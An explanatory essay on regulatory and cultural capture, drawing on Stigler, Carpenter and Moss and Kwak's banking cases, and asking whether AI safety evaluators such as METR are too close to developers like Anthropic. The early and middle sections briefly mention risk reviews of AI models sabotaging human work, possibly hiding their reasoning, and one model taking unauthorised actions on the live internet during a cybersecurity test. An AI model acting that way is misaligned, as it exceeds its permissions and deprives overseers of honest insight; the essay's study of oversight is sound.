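# Cultural capture and AI safety researchers' ties to AI developers

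## What is regulatory capture, and who are AI safety researchers?

Regulatory capture happens when an industry's influence repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry's own. Economists first explained it by self-interest in the form of campaign money, votes and the prospect of a job. The legal scholar James Kwak later described another route, cultural capture, in which shared identity, status and relationships shape what regulators believe is right. Critics now suspect something similar of AI safety researchers, who study how advanced AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Many work for the developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. Others check the developers' claims from outside, mostly without legal power over the companies.

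A case from October 2025 shows why the suspicion is hard to settle. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published a trial assessment of whether its models might sabotage human work. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, concluded that there was a very low but not negligible risk of the models acting on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems and assesses developers' safety claims, reviewed the report and agreed. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), a few of its staff had already given informal feedback on earlier drafts. METR has also disclosed that some staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies", and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges (2026) quotes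 that disclosure in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* and answers the title's question with an unqualified no. The two organisations also share an outlook, since METR describes its mission in terms of the danger that humanity loses control of AI, which is close to the danger assessed in Anthropic's report.

METR's staff did, however, raise six significant issues and seventeen minor ones in an earlier version of the report, and three significant and nine minor ones remained in the final version. They also asked how far training might have taught the models to hide their reasoning. Anthropic had first called the training pressure to do so negligible, but METR recounts that it looked again, found evidence that this might be wrong, and revised parts of its report. The two sides agreed after some real argument, but they know each other, and readers cannot see most of the evidence.

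### Why industries get the rules they want

The classic theory of capture leaves out friendship and outlook. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation, which then operates primarily for the industry's benefit rather than to protect the public. The state can use its power of coercion to pay subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products and enforce prices. Stigler expected every industry with enough political power to seek control over entry in particular. Cash subsidies are often less useful to an industry because they attract new firms that share the money. He used this to explain why American oil refiners had sought import quotas, which cost the public $5 billion or more a year, when a much smaller cash subsidy would have been worth as much to the industry.

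Stigler argued that democracies put up with this because only the firms that benefit have enough at stake to act. Suppose a rule takes one dollar a year from each of 100 million people and hands the total to ten firms. Each firm gains $10 million, which is reason enough to hire lobbyists. Each citizen loses a dollar, which is too little to justify an evening spent reading about the rule, let alone campaigning against it. Elections don't correct this, since people vote rarely and on everything at once. A legislator who refuses favours to ten large industries makes ten determined opponents, and can't stay in office on the mild gratitude of everyone else. In return for favours, the industries give political parties votes and resources, including campaign contributions, fund-raising and jobs for party workers. According to an essay in ProMarket (2021), Stigler drew on the economist Mancur Olson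 for the conclusion that a compact group of producers will organise more successfully than a scattered public.

Stigler's best evidence came from state limits on the size and weight of trucks. By the early 1930s trucks were taking short-haul freight from the railways, and every US state had such limits. If the limits followed economic interests, they should have been looser where farmers owned many trucks, where railway hauls were long (so that trucks competed with them less) and where the roads were good. All three relationships ran in the predicted direction, and together they accounted for about half of the variation among states in limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. The purpose was barely disguised in Texas and Louisiana, which set a payload limit of 7,000 pounds for a truck that served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the railway, and 14,000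 pounds for a truck that served only one. A second test, on when states began to license occupations such as barbering and dentistry, gave much weaker results, which Stigler conceded were "not robust".

Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, note that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article that made it famous. Another essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming as the first of the article's weaknesses and gives the line about industries acquiring their regulation as the main example. The more important limitation for the question of AI safety researchers is that Stigler's theory explains officials' behaviour by their rewards and gives no role to their sincere beliefs. Stigler thought criticising the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated American railways, for favouring the railways was as pointless as criticising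 a grocery chain for selling groceries. He argued that preaching to the commissioners would achieve nothing and that what they were rewarded for had to change.

### What would count as proof

After four decades of research following Stigler's work, Carpenter and Moss (2014) worried in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* that scholars were finding capture far too easily. Scholars usually looked at who gained from a rule and inferred that the winners had arranged it. But almost any rule benefits someone, and an industry can gain from a regulator's mistake, from coincidence, or as a by-product of a rule that serves the public well.

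Their own definition is stricter. Capture occurs when regulation, as written or as applied, is consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest and towards the industry's "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Anyone who alleges it should therefore supply:

1. an account of the public interest, stated clearly enough that somebody could show it to be wrong;
2. evidence that policy shifted away from that interest and towards the industry's;
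3. evidence that the industry deliberately worked for the shift, and did so effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

Much of the famous evidence for capture fails the third requirement. In an often-quoted letter of 1892, the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the new Interstate Commerce Commission, because such a body would grow more inclined over time to take the railways' view. Carpenter and Moss observe that the letter proves only that one man with a stake in the outcome predicted capture. They think the Civil Aeronautics Board, which by Stigler's account had not let in a new trunk airline since 1938, may be the closest American case to a full demonstration, but they still find proof of the industry's role elusive.

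Carpenter and Moss accept that their strict standard will miss some real cases, and they apply it to cultural capture too. They allow that a culturally captured regulator may be unaware of being captured, but they require intent on the industry's part. If a developer befriended its evaluators without intending to make them more lenient, and they became more lenient anyway, the case would fail the third requirement. A looser definition, which required only that the industry's influence caused the shift, would include it. People who disagree about whether AI safety researchers are captured may partly be disagreeing about whether capture requires intent.

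Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it strong when the public would be better off with no regulation at all, or with a complete replacement of the policy and the agency. It is weak when industry influence has reduced the benefit of regulation but left it positive overall. Suppose a rule written purely in the public interest would be worth 100 to the public. Capture is weak if industry pressure cuts that value to 60, and strong if it cuts it to minus 10. These definitions don't depend on the regulator's motives, so regulation that officials run entirely for the industry's sake would be only weakly captured if it still did the public some good. In a later chapter, Moss and Carpenter write that most regulatory systems, perhaps all, are weakly captured, and that they suspect strong capture is far less common. By the same reasoning, a safety review that went a little easy on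 a developer could still be better than no review.

Stigler was thinking of industries that acquire rules to shut out rivals. Carpenter and Moss add "corrosive capture," in which firms get rules weakened or left unenforced, and they expect cultural capture to be mostly corrosive. A whole industry can unite more easily behind the message that regulation costs too much than behind a barrier that helps some firms and hurts others.

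### Who makes the judgements about AI risk

Company safety staff make the first and usually the most consequential judgement of a model's risks, because they see the most. Anthropic's staff periodically assess how likely the company's models are to contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, says it is "very unlikely" that a model has severe misalignment that pervades its behaviour and has escaped notice. Misalignment means, roughly, that a model pursues ends its developer did not intend. The same report raised the company's estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from very low to low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

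Such ratings can rest on the opinions of a few people. In February 2026 Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. Its standard tests had become too easy to be informative, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Five did not at first choose the lowest option, a chance below 50% within three months. Anthropic contacted those five and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) reports that one of the five had never directly answered the question.

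Outside evaluators judge whether a developer's evidence, including evidence the public never sees, supports its conclusions, and whether the passages it redacts would change a reader's assessment. METR accepted the February report's conclusion that the risk was very low but called the report's evidence inadequate to establish it. METR's staff relied instead on their own tests and on months of public use without credible reports of such automation. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* extended this work to AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

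Evaluators' access varies widely, even with the same developer. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal August report and described their review as relatively lightweight. METR had extensive non-public data for a companion review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agrees that catastrophic risk was low, but METR's reviewers, unlike the company, thought Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. In October 2026 Anthropic began to embed evaluators. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team and named the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as further evaluators. Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's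 offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

Academics have less access to unreleased models. Others rely on them to judge what the research as a whole supports and whether tests measure what their designers intend. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chaired the first International AI Safety Report in 2025, in which about a hundred experts summarised the evidence for governments. University researchers also train many of the people developers and evaluators later hire.

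Grantmakers decide which of these questions to fund. They rarely publish a verdict on a particular model, but an evaluator that depends on donations exists because donors considered its work worth funding. METR is one such evaluator, and its supporters include The Audacious Project, Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts, and pooled funds such as Longview Philanthropy's.

Much of the money for AI safety has come from donors in effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find ways to do the most good. The movement formed around 2010, largely in Oxford and among American charity evaluators, and its early followers mostly compared charities by how much each donation reduced poverty and disease. Many of them later concluded that risks from advanced AI deserved similar attention, because a catastrophe could kill vast numbers of people and prevent all future generations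 from existing, and very few people were working to stop one. The largest funder associated with the movement, Open Philanthropy, renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. Many safety researchers have no connection with effective altruism, and some dislike it.

Government AI institutes test models for the state, and ministries without such expertise depend on their findings. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute also reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges the incident. The European AI Office is closer to the kind of body Stigler wrote about, since it oversees the European Union's legal rules for general-purpose models.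 These groups also depend on one another. METR receives funding from the British institute and has a contract to advise the European office on assessing the risk of losing control of AI.

### Capture or convergence

Capture and convergence are rival explanations for why people in these groups agree with a developer. Capture means that the developer's influence changed their judgement, whether through pay and access or through identity, status and personal ties. Convergence means that they agree for other reasons. They may have found the same evidence persuasive, or they may have held the same beliefs before the developer existed, because its founders came from the same circles.

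Both explanations can be partly true of one person, and both predict that METR would agree with Anthropic in October 2025. They make different predictions about what METR's reviewers would have concluded from the same files if they had never met the authors, shared a building with their colleagues or needed the company's cooperation for the next review.

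## How does cultural capture work?

Kwak developed the theory to explain conduct that Stigler's account of rewards explains poorly. In the two decades before the financial crisis of 2007–2009, American bank regulators mostly gave banks what they wanted, and many regulators seem to have believed this was good for the public. Kwak (2014) lists examples in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*. The Federal Reserve let banks expand into the securities business. All four main banking agencies relaxed the capital rules for structured financial products, so that banks could package and sell more loans without setting aside much money against losses. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices the securities markets, let the big investment banks use their own models to calculate their capital, which gave them more room to borrow. Kwak thinks many such policies contributed to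 the crisis.

Kwak concedes, however, that regulatory capture is hard to prove here by Carpenter and Moss's standard, which requires showing that deregulation was clearly against the public interest as people could have known it at the time. A bad outcome isn't enough to show this, because there were plausible arguments that freer markets would make credit cheaper and easier to get. Kwak therefore asks why officials who faced a real dispute kept siding with the banks.

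The chapter opens with a lawsuit about credit card late fees. In 1992 Barbara Smiley, a Californian, sued Citibank over charges such as $15 for each month she missed a payment deadline. She argued that the fees broke California law. But Citibank issued its cards from South Dakota, where the fees were legal, and a federal statute of 1864 lets a national bank charge its customers "interest" at the rate its home state allows. The case depended on whether a late fee counts as interest. In March 1995, with the litigation under way, Citibank's main federal regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), proposed a rule that counted late fees as interest. The Supreme Court deferred to the OCC the following year, and Citibank won.

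Kwak presents this as an agency issuing a rule that helped a company it supervised win a lawsuit. In *Smiley v. Citibank (South Dakota), N. A.* (1996), the U.S. Supreme Court accepted that litigation had prompted the rule but treated this as irrelevant. Its opinion also records facts that make the episode look less sinister. California's courts had dismissed Smiley's claim before the OCC proposed the rule, and Colorado's highest court had read the statute the same way, though New Jersey's had not. Twenty-two states backed Smiley and fourteen backed Citibank. The OCC's chief counsel, quoted in American Banker's *Supreme Court Upholds Nationwide Card Charges*, thought the outcome was efficient because banks could charge late payers instead of raising rates for everyone. Kwak acknowledges in a footnote that the OCC might simply have been interpreting the statute. The case is a good example of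 the situation that interests him, in which the industry's position is at least arguable, but it's poor evidence that anybody was captured.

Kwak proposes that officials form their beliefs partly for reasons unrelated to personal gain or the merits of an argument. They are more likely to adopt a position if it comes from someone they see as part of their own group, someone they see as higher in status, or someone in their social network. He imagines an agency employee who meets a lawyer for a Wall Street bank. The two went to the same law school, the lawyer earns several times as much, and their children may go to the same school. These influences often occur together, but they don't have to. The employee might identify strongly as a civil servant and distrust everything the lawyer represents, but still see her regularly because of the children.

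### Identity

Kwak draws here on social identity theory, from psychology. In this theory, everyone belongs to several groups at once, and the most salient one at a given moment influences what they think and do. People tend to trust members of their own group more. They also get some satisfaction from behaving as they think a member should, even without material reward.

Either tendency could affect a regulator. She might trust information from bankers more because she feels she is one of them. Or she might be influenced by how she sees her own job. An official who sees herself as the steward of an efficient financial system will be more open to the OCC's argument about late fees than one who sees herself as defending the little guy against large corporations, even if both want ordinary people to be better off.

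The best experiment Kwak cites on this point used real groups. *The Impact of Group Membership on Cooperation and Norm Enforcement* (Goette, Huffman and Meier, 2006) used the Swiss Army's random assignment of new officers to platoons for a four-week course. After three weeks, 116 officers played a game in pairs. Each could keep their 20 points or pass them all to the other player, and the researchers doubled any points passed. If both players passed, both ended with 40, but each could do better individually by keeping. Of the officers whose partner came from their own platoon, 69% passed their points, compared with 50% of those whose partner came from another platoon. Because the army had formed the platoons at random, the gap can't be due to similar people having sought each other out. The officers also had little reason to worry about their reputations, since they played anonymously and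 received their money by post after the course ended.

Kwak doesn't mention two details of the study that matter for capture. Officers expected more cooperation from their own platoon (57%) than from another (41%), and once the researchers accounted for these expectations, the effect of the platoon itself became small and insignificant. Shared membership seems to have changed whom the officers trusted to behave well, which fits Kwak's claim about regulators quite closely.

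The other detail fits less well. In a second game, another 112 officers could fine players for keeping their points. These officers are the study's closest equivalent to regulators, and they fined offenders from their own platoon just as heavily as offenders from elsewhere. They fined more heavily when the victim was from their own platoon. If bank regulators behave like this, a regulator who identifies with bankers won't necessarily excuse a banker's misconduct, but she may punish it less when the victims are customers she sees as outsiders.

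In *Group Membership, Competition, and Altruistic versus Antisocial Punishment* (2010), Goette, Huffman and colleagues again found more cooperation within platoons, this time in experiments with 525 Swiss officers. That cooperation grew stronger when platoons competed. The repeated result makes the finding more credible, although much the same team ran both studies.

Kwak also cites a study of identity priming, which has held up much worse. In 1999 the psychologists Margaret Shih, Todd Pittinsky and Nalini Ambady gave a mathematics test to 46 Asian American women, after questions that reminded some of their ethnicity and others of their sex. The women reminded of being Asian did best and those reminded of being female did worst. Kwak takes this to show that people can switch identities without noticing, and that their behaviour changes when they do. Gibson, Losee and Vitiello (2014), in *A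 Replication Attempt of Stereotype Susceptibility*, repeated the test with 158 women and found no significant difference overall, but did find one among the 127 who knew the stereotypes about Asians, women and mathematics. Moon and Roeder (2014), in *A Secondary Replication Attempt of Stereotype Susceptibility*, then tested 139 women and found no effect even among those who knew the stereotypes.

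So there is little reason to think a passing reminder can switch a regulator from one identity to another. Kwak's theory doesn't really depend on this, since the identities that matter in banking are ones people hold for years.

Kwak thinks identity favoured the banking industry for two reasons. One was the revolving door, the movement of staff between an industry and the bodies that regulate it. Between 2009 and the middle of 2010, 148 former employees of financial regulators registered as lobbyists. Kwak infers that regulators and the industry's representatives are "the same people, only at different points in their careers". The other reason was that until 2010 no federal agency had protecting bank customers as its main job, so people rarely became bank regulators to do that. Kwak contrasts this with the Environmental Protection Agency, whose recruits tend to arrive with strong views about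 protecting the environment.

Kwak illustrates the resulting attitude with an anecdote from 2010. Staff who were setting up the new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau visited a large financial institution, and an executive from another office introduced himself to someone he took for one of the visitors. "No, I'm one of you," the person replied, and explained that they worked for the bank's existing regulator. Kwak gives no source for the story. The remark may also have meant little more than "I work in this building", because a large bank's main regulator usually keeps some of its employees on site. Still, it's an odd thing for a regulator to say to a bank executive, and Kwak attributes it partly to close daily contact.

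### Status

People often defer to those with relevant expertise, which is usually sensible. Kwak is concerned with deference to prestigious people on matters unrelated to the source of their prestige. One of his sources describes a culture in which people listen more to great turtle hunters than to others on public affairs, though being good at hunting turtles is no evidence of political skill. To explain such behaviour, Kwak suggests that people may treat the conduct of high-status individuals as a kind of instruction, or may copy it in the hope of gaining some of their status.

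Kwak cites an experiment in which the economists Sheryl Ball and Catherine Eckel gave participants a trivia quiz and labelled some of them "stars". Participants believed the label reflected their scores, but the researchers had in effect assigned it at random. The participants then played an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Proposers offered more to stars. They may have thought that people who do well at quizzes deserve more, or would be quicker to reject a low offer. Kwak responds that even then, status in one field would be affecting behaviour in another.

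Cagri Kumru and Lise Vesterlund tested something closer to adopting other people's ideas in an experiment on charitable giving. They found that low-status participants tended to copy high-status participants who gave first, while high-status participants were less likely to copy low-status ones. But these experiments are games for modest sums, which are very different from an official's judgement on a capital rule.

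Finance had plenty of status before the crisis. Bankers were very rich, films and books had made them glamorous, and financial institutions hired 40% of the Princeton seniors who went straight into work. Academic prestige mattered too. Banks wanted to calculate their capital requirements with statistical models of how much they might lose. The older rules were plainly crude, treating every mortgage as exactly half as risky as every commercial loan. Regulators who couldn't follow the mathematics had to choose between those rules and a largely untested theory backed by famous economists.

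It's hard to say that officials were wrong to be impressed by academic prestige. Kwak grants that academic endorsement may be a fair sign that a theory is correct, and a Nobel Prize's influence is hard to separate from the reasons for awarding it. But academic standing didn't always persuade officials. In 2005 Raghuram Rajan, whom Kwak calls one of the world's leading finance scholars, told the Federal Reserve's main policy conference that financial liberalisation was making the system less stable. The Federal Reserve's vice chair and a former Treasury secretary criticised him strongly, and policy didn't change. Perhaps the banks' kind of status counted for more than Rajan's, but officials may also have given weight to prestige mainly when it supported what they already believed.

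### Relationships

The mechanism here is that people want to be well thought of by those they see regularly. Kwak expects the pressure to be stronger when others can see what a person does and meet that person often. He quotes the blogger Steve Randy Waldman, who went to a meeting with Treasury officials in 2009 and came away flattered, grateful and more sympathetic to them than before. "I have been corrupted, a little," Waldman wrote. Kwak attended a similar meeting the next year and says the only material benefit offered was cookies.

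Some of the evidence comes from trust games, in which one player sends money to another, the experimenter increases the amount, and the recipient decides how much to return. When Edward Glaeser and colleagues had college students play this game, the share that recipients returned depended partly on how socially connected the two players were. (Students of higher social status also got more back, so Kwak also uses the study as evidence for the influence of status.) The researchers didn't assign friendships at random, so students who knew each other may also have had more in common or expected to meet again.

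Alexandre Mas and Enrico Moretti studied this question in a real workplace, among supermarket cashiers. They found that a cashier's productivity depended on that of the cashiers directly behind her, who could watch her work, but not if their shifts rarely overlapped with hers. This matches Kwak's predictions about visibility and repeated contact. However, the pressure made the cashiers work harder around productive colleagues. Whether such pressure corrupts anyone's judgement depends on what the people watching want.

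In principle, then, a regulator's friendships could favour consumers as easily as banks. Kwak gives two reasons why they favoured banks. Regulators already shared more social networks with bankers and their lawyers than with consumer advocates. The industry also had the resources to maintain relationships. Public groups can organise around a big vote in Congress, but they struggle to visit regulators month after month to discuss the details of rules. Early in 2011 Gary Gensler, who chaired the agency that regulates derivatives, said that more than 90% of 475 recent meetings had probably been with larger institutions or corporations. This extends Stigler's argument about small groups with large stakes, because the advantage that lets an industry outspend the public also lets it become more familiar to regulators.

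Of the three mechanisms, identity has the firmest support, at least for the effects of real and lasting group membership. Swiss soldiers were assigned to platoons at random, the setting was natural, and the larger study agreed with the smaller one. The cashier study provides useful field evidence for relationships, while the case for status relies more on laboratory games. But all of this research measures generosity, trust, imitation or effort, not whether professionals judge evidence more leniently when it comes from people they like or admire. Testing that would require studies of professionals doing their jobs.

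### When is cultural capture likely?

Identity, status and relationships are ordinary parts of human contact, so they can't by themselves explain why regulation became friendlier to banks when it did. Kwak thinks that circumstances made them more powerful. Banks were inventing products for which no settled rules existed, finance was becoming harder to understand, lobbying had grown and bankers' pay had pulled far ahead of officials'. More generally, he expects cultural capture to be particularly important under five conditions:

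1. the industry's representatives and its regulators are very similar people;
2. the industry has a notable social purpose with which regulators can identify;
3. the industry has high social, cultural or intellectual status;
4. there are many social connections between the industry and its regulators;
5. the issues are technically complex, and it isn't clear how the benefits of different policies are shared.

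Technical difficulty helps explain why social ties would change officials' decisions. An official who can't check an argument relies more on trust and on the credentials and reputation of the person making it. In an interview with ProMarket, Kwak said he thought the technology industry was a likely candidate for cultural capture because it is highly technical and people see it as the future. He added that technology companies often face strong opponents, such as the telecoms companies that fought them over net neutrality, whereas nobody with much power had opposed the expansion of mortgage lending in the early 2000s.

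Kwak describes cultural capture partly as a substitute for material capture. If bribes were legal, they would be the simplest way for an industry to get what it wants. The harder it becomes to offer bribes and their legal equivalents, the more an industry can gain from social influence.

Cultural capture can also make material capture easier by relieving cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs and actions conflict. Imagine a regulator who sees her job as protecting ordinary people and believes that banks harm them. Siding with the banks might help her career, but it would make her uncomfortable. If she comes to believe that free markets are good for ordinary people, she can side with the banks without that discomfort. Identity, status and friendship all make this belief easier to adopt. On this account, an official's sincerity doesn't rule out self-interest, because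 self-interest may have helped to produce the belief. Kwak supports this account with an economic theory of dissonance but offers no evidence that particular regulators went through the process.

Cultural capture can happen without anyone in the industry planning it. Kwak told ProMarket that it is "not conspiratorial" and is to some extent a side effect of how business is done, though he said a lobbying group that read his chapter might try to exploit it more. He accepts that it is not necessarily capture as Carpenter and Moss define it, because their definition requires intent.

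Several other writers have proposed similar ideas, and Kwak discusses four that are easily confused with his own:

- The economist Willem Buiter used "cognitive regulatory capture" for officials who absorb an industry's aims and view of reality "as if by osmosis". It names the change in outlook, while Kwak tries to explain the social pressures that bring it about.
- Steven Davidoff's "social capture" concerns the effect of regulators' social networks on their worldview, which makes it close to the relationships part of Kwak's theory.
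- "Deep capture", a term from Jon Hanson and David Yosifon, is much broader, since it covers influence over how people think throughout society as well as in government.
- Wendy Wagner's "information capture" happens when interest groups bury an agency in complex material that the law obliges it to consider. It can work on officials who feel no sympathy for the industry at all.

### Can anyone tell it from sincere belief?

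The main objection to the theory is that a culturally captured regulator looks exactly like one who has honestly concluded that the industry is right. Kwak acknowledged this difficulty in the blog post *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture*, recalling that the hard part of writing the paper had been to distinguish cultural capture from "plain old ideology". The chapter also lists other reasons why deregulation became so popular in Washington. Academic finance seemed to justify it, think tanks and media outlets promoted it, and presidents from Ronald Reagan onwards appointed officials who had long favoured it. Kwak claims only that cultural capture probably "lent a helping hand".

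Kwak also concedes that it will usually be impossible to prove that cultural capture decided the outcome. A person's beliefs always have several explanations, and social influence works best when it favors beliefs that already have a plausible justification. Experimenters can isolate one influence from another, but he doubts that anyone could do this with regulatory policy.

Kwak replies that people shouldn't dismiss the idea just because they can't test it in this way. He argues that it would defy common sense to assume officials are immune to influences that affect everyone else, and that if governments guard only against bribery and similar practices, they leave every other channel open to interest groups. He suggests remedies such as appointing internal devil's advocates. This is a reasonable argument for taking precautions, but it doesn't show that a particular group of officials was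 captured, and critics can't use it to infer capture from close ties.

Cultural capture is also harder to separate from ideology than the objection suggests. Kwak doesn't deny that regulators acted on their ideology, but asks how they came to hold it. Two officials may believe in free markets for what both consider good reasons, though one would have stayed sceptical without years of friendly contact with bankers. That official may have no way of knowing that the contact made the difference.

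### The Goldman Sachs email

Two years after the chapter appeared, Kwak thought he had found something close to proof of cultural capture in an email from Reid Muoio, who led the SEC's team on complex mortgage securities. Kwak (2016), in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, called the email a smoking gun.

The team was investigating Abacus, an investment that Goldman Sachs had created so that a hedge fund, Paulson & Co., could bet against the American housing market. ProPublica's *Why Haven't Bankers Been Punished* reports that the fund had secretly influenced the choice of mortgage bonds to improve its odds, and that Goldman didn't fully inform the German bank on the other side of the bet. Goldman and the fund dispute that the deal was fraudulent. In 2009 the SEC's staff planned to charge Goldman and one midlevel trader, Fabrice Tourre. James Kidney, the trial lawyer on the case, also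 wanted to pursue Tourre's superiors and the hedge fund, but Muoio resisted.

In the email, Muoio congratulated colleagues on their work, wrote about the devastating effect of SEC lawsuits on real people, and described most defendants as "good people who have done one bad thing". Goldman settled for $550 million in July 2010. The SEC sued only one person at the bank, Tourre, and a jury later found him liable.

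Kwak concludes that Muoio based his charging decision on sympathy for securities defendants as a class, because Muoio saw them as people like himself. Kwak thinks the SEC's lawyers wanted to feel part of a sophisticated club, whether or not they wanted jobs on Wall Street.

The email shows sympathy, but it shows cultural capture only if the industry's influence produced that sympathy and the sympathy changed whom the SEC charged. Kwak has little evidence for either. Muoio told ProPublica that he saw no basis for alleging capture, since he had never worked in industry or finance and had brought major cases against banks. That answers a charge of material capture better than it answers Kwak's charge of cultural capture, because a person can identify with an industry without having worked in it. But Kwak says nothing about Muoio's friends, contacts or background that would show the industry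 influenced him.

Kidney shared some of the feeling. He replied that he fully agreed a lawsuit could be devastating, and that the SEC had sued "little guys" too often on flimsy charges, but he still wanted to charge more people at the top.

Muoio also had ordinary legal reasons for a narrow case. The SEC had direct evidence of misleading statements by Tourre, who admitted that he was mainly responsible for the problematic disclosures, but it lacked such evidence against senior executives. Muoio worried that charging the hedge fund would weaken and delay a solid case against Goldman. He also didn't make the final decision. Robert Khuzami, the SEC's director of enforcement, decided against charging Tourre's immediate superior, saying the decision was extremely difficult and citing the lack of consensus among the staff. Kwak admits that he can't judge whether the SEC could have won the broader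 case, but insists that the chance of winning wasn't the only factor. The Justice Department later investigated Goldman over mortgage securities, far more thoroughly in Kidney's view, and settled for about $5 billion without charging any individuals.

A later email from Muoio, which ProPublica also published, arguably supports Kwak better. In it, Muoio attributed most of the losses in the crisis to greed, arrogance and stupidity, "of which we are all guilty from time to time". This does put regulators and bankers in the same group, but people can reach this view of human nature without Wall Street's influence.

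Kidney's explanation differs from Kwak's. In *Why I (Belatedly) Blew the Whistle on the SEC's Failure*, Kidney (2016) says he has "zero evidence" that his colleagues acted unlawfully or mainly to protect Goldman. He blames a wish for quick publicity and the SEC's habit, since 1996, of choosing enforcement directors who had defended Wall Street clients. At the time, he warned colleagues against adopting the thinking of the people who sponsored such deals, which is close to Kwak's idea. But he told ProPublica that he sees capture as officials becoming timid under criticism from their bosses, Congress and the industry. Lawyers who were afraid of a fight could have been just as lenient without identifying with bankers.

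One way to separate these explanations is to compare how the same lawyers treated defendants they had less in common with. Kidney thought the SEC had put more time and effort into much smaller insider-trading cases. That is suggestive, but the evidence in those cases may have differed as well as the people involved.

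## Has cultural capture been measured in other professions?

No study has yet measured every step of cultural capture. Researchers would have to show that contact with an industry led people to identify with it, admire it or befriend its staff, and that this made their judgements more lenient. The closest survey, of Dutch financial supervisors, measured how far they identified with the industry but did not record their decisions. Studies of American patent examiners and SEC lawyers together cover thousands of decisions, but they did not measure how the officials felt about the people they dealt with.

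### Do supervisors identify with the industry?

Kwak doubted that anyone could isolate social influence on regulatory policy. In *I Just Cannot Get You Out of My Head* (2014), Veltrop and de Haan, who both worked at the Dutch central bank, took the more modest approach of asking supervisors about their loyalties. They sent an anonymous survey to everyone who supervised financial firms at the bank or at the country's markets authority, and analysed 254 responses. Supervisors rated six statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), including that criticism of the financial sector felt like a personal insult and that they usually said "we" rather than "they" when talking about the sector.

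Most supervisors didn't see themselves as part of the financial industry. The average score for identifying with it was 3.2, below the midpoint of 4, compared with 4.5 for the supervisory profession and 4.8 for their own institution. Supervisors who had worked in finance longer identified with it slightly more, by about a fifth of a point for roughly six extra years.

The survey's measure of performance is its weakest part. Because the responses were anonymous, Veltrop and de Haan couldn't link them to anyone's record, so they asked supervisors how their boss would rate them on statements such as "adequately completes assigned duties". After adjusting for other differences, they found that each extra point of identification with the industry was associated with a rating about 0.12 points lower on a seven-point scale. This relationship held among supervisors who identified weakly with their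 profession but not among those who identified with it strongly. Veltrop and de Haan conclude that a strong professional identity protects against capture.

They also write that supervisors who came from the industry are more lenient towards it, but they did not measure leniency. Performance ratings are not a reliable measure of it, because a boss who prefers leniency could give an excellent rating to a supervisor who approves everything and a poor one to a strict supervisor for being slow.

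The negative result also depends on comparing supervisors with similar levels of professional identification. The raw correlation between identifying with the industry and performance was only -0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero in a sample of this size. Supervisors who identified with the industry also tended to identify with their profession (a correlation of 0.40), and professional identification went with higher ratings. Adjusting for it is legitimate, but the positive correlation between the two identities fits poorly with a theory that treats them as rivals.

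In Veltrop and de Haan's regression, longer-serving supervisors identified slightly more with the industry, and the association was statistically significant. Yet the paper says that time spent as a supervisor doesn't affect identification with the industry, and uses this to argue against rotating staff. Perhaps supervisors grow closer to an industry by supervising it, as Kwak's theory would predict. Supervisors hired earlier may also have been different to begin with, and a single survey can't distinguish these explanations.

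Still, this study comes closer than the others to separating culture from pay. It measures identity directly, and people who left a bank years ago no longer receive pay from it. The separation is incomplete because ten years in banking also improves a person's chances of going back, and the survey had no question about who hoped to return. Researchers studying another profession could reuse both identity scales almost word for word. They would need a better outcome measure, such as the leniency of written judgements, graded by outsiders who didn't know who wrote them.

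### What does deference look like from inside?

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which supervises some of the largest American banks, has produced unusually frank evidence about its own staff. Beim (2014), a finance professor at Columbia University and former banker, told a Senate committee that the bank's president, William Dudley, had invited him in late spring 2009 to study systemic risk. According to ProPublica, the study was meant to explain why the New York Fed had failed to see the financial crisis coming. Beim and a team of eight senior staff interviewed dozens of employees and wrote a 27-page report that they expected to remain secret.

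Beim reported that some people believed supervisors had shown "excessive deference to banks" and had been less forceful as a result. One supervisor told him, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Senior officials asked Beim to remove the remark, and he refused. The report became public only in 2011, when the official inquiry into the crisis released it with hundreds of other documents.

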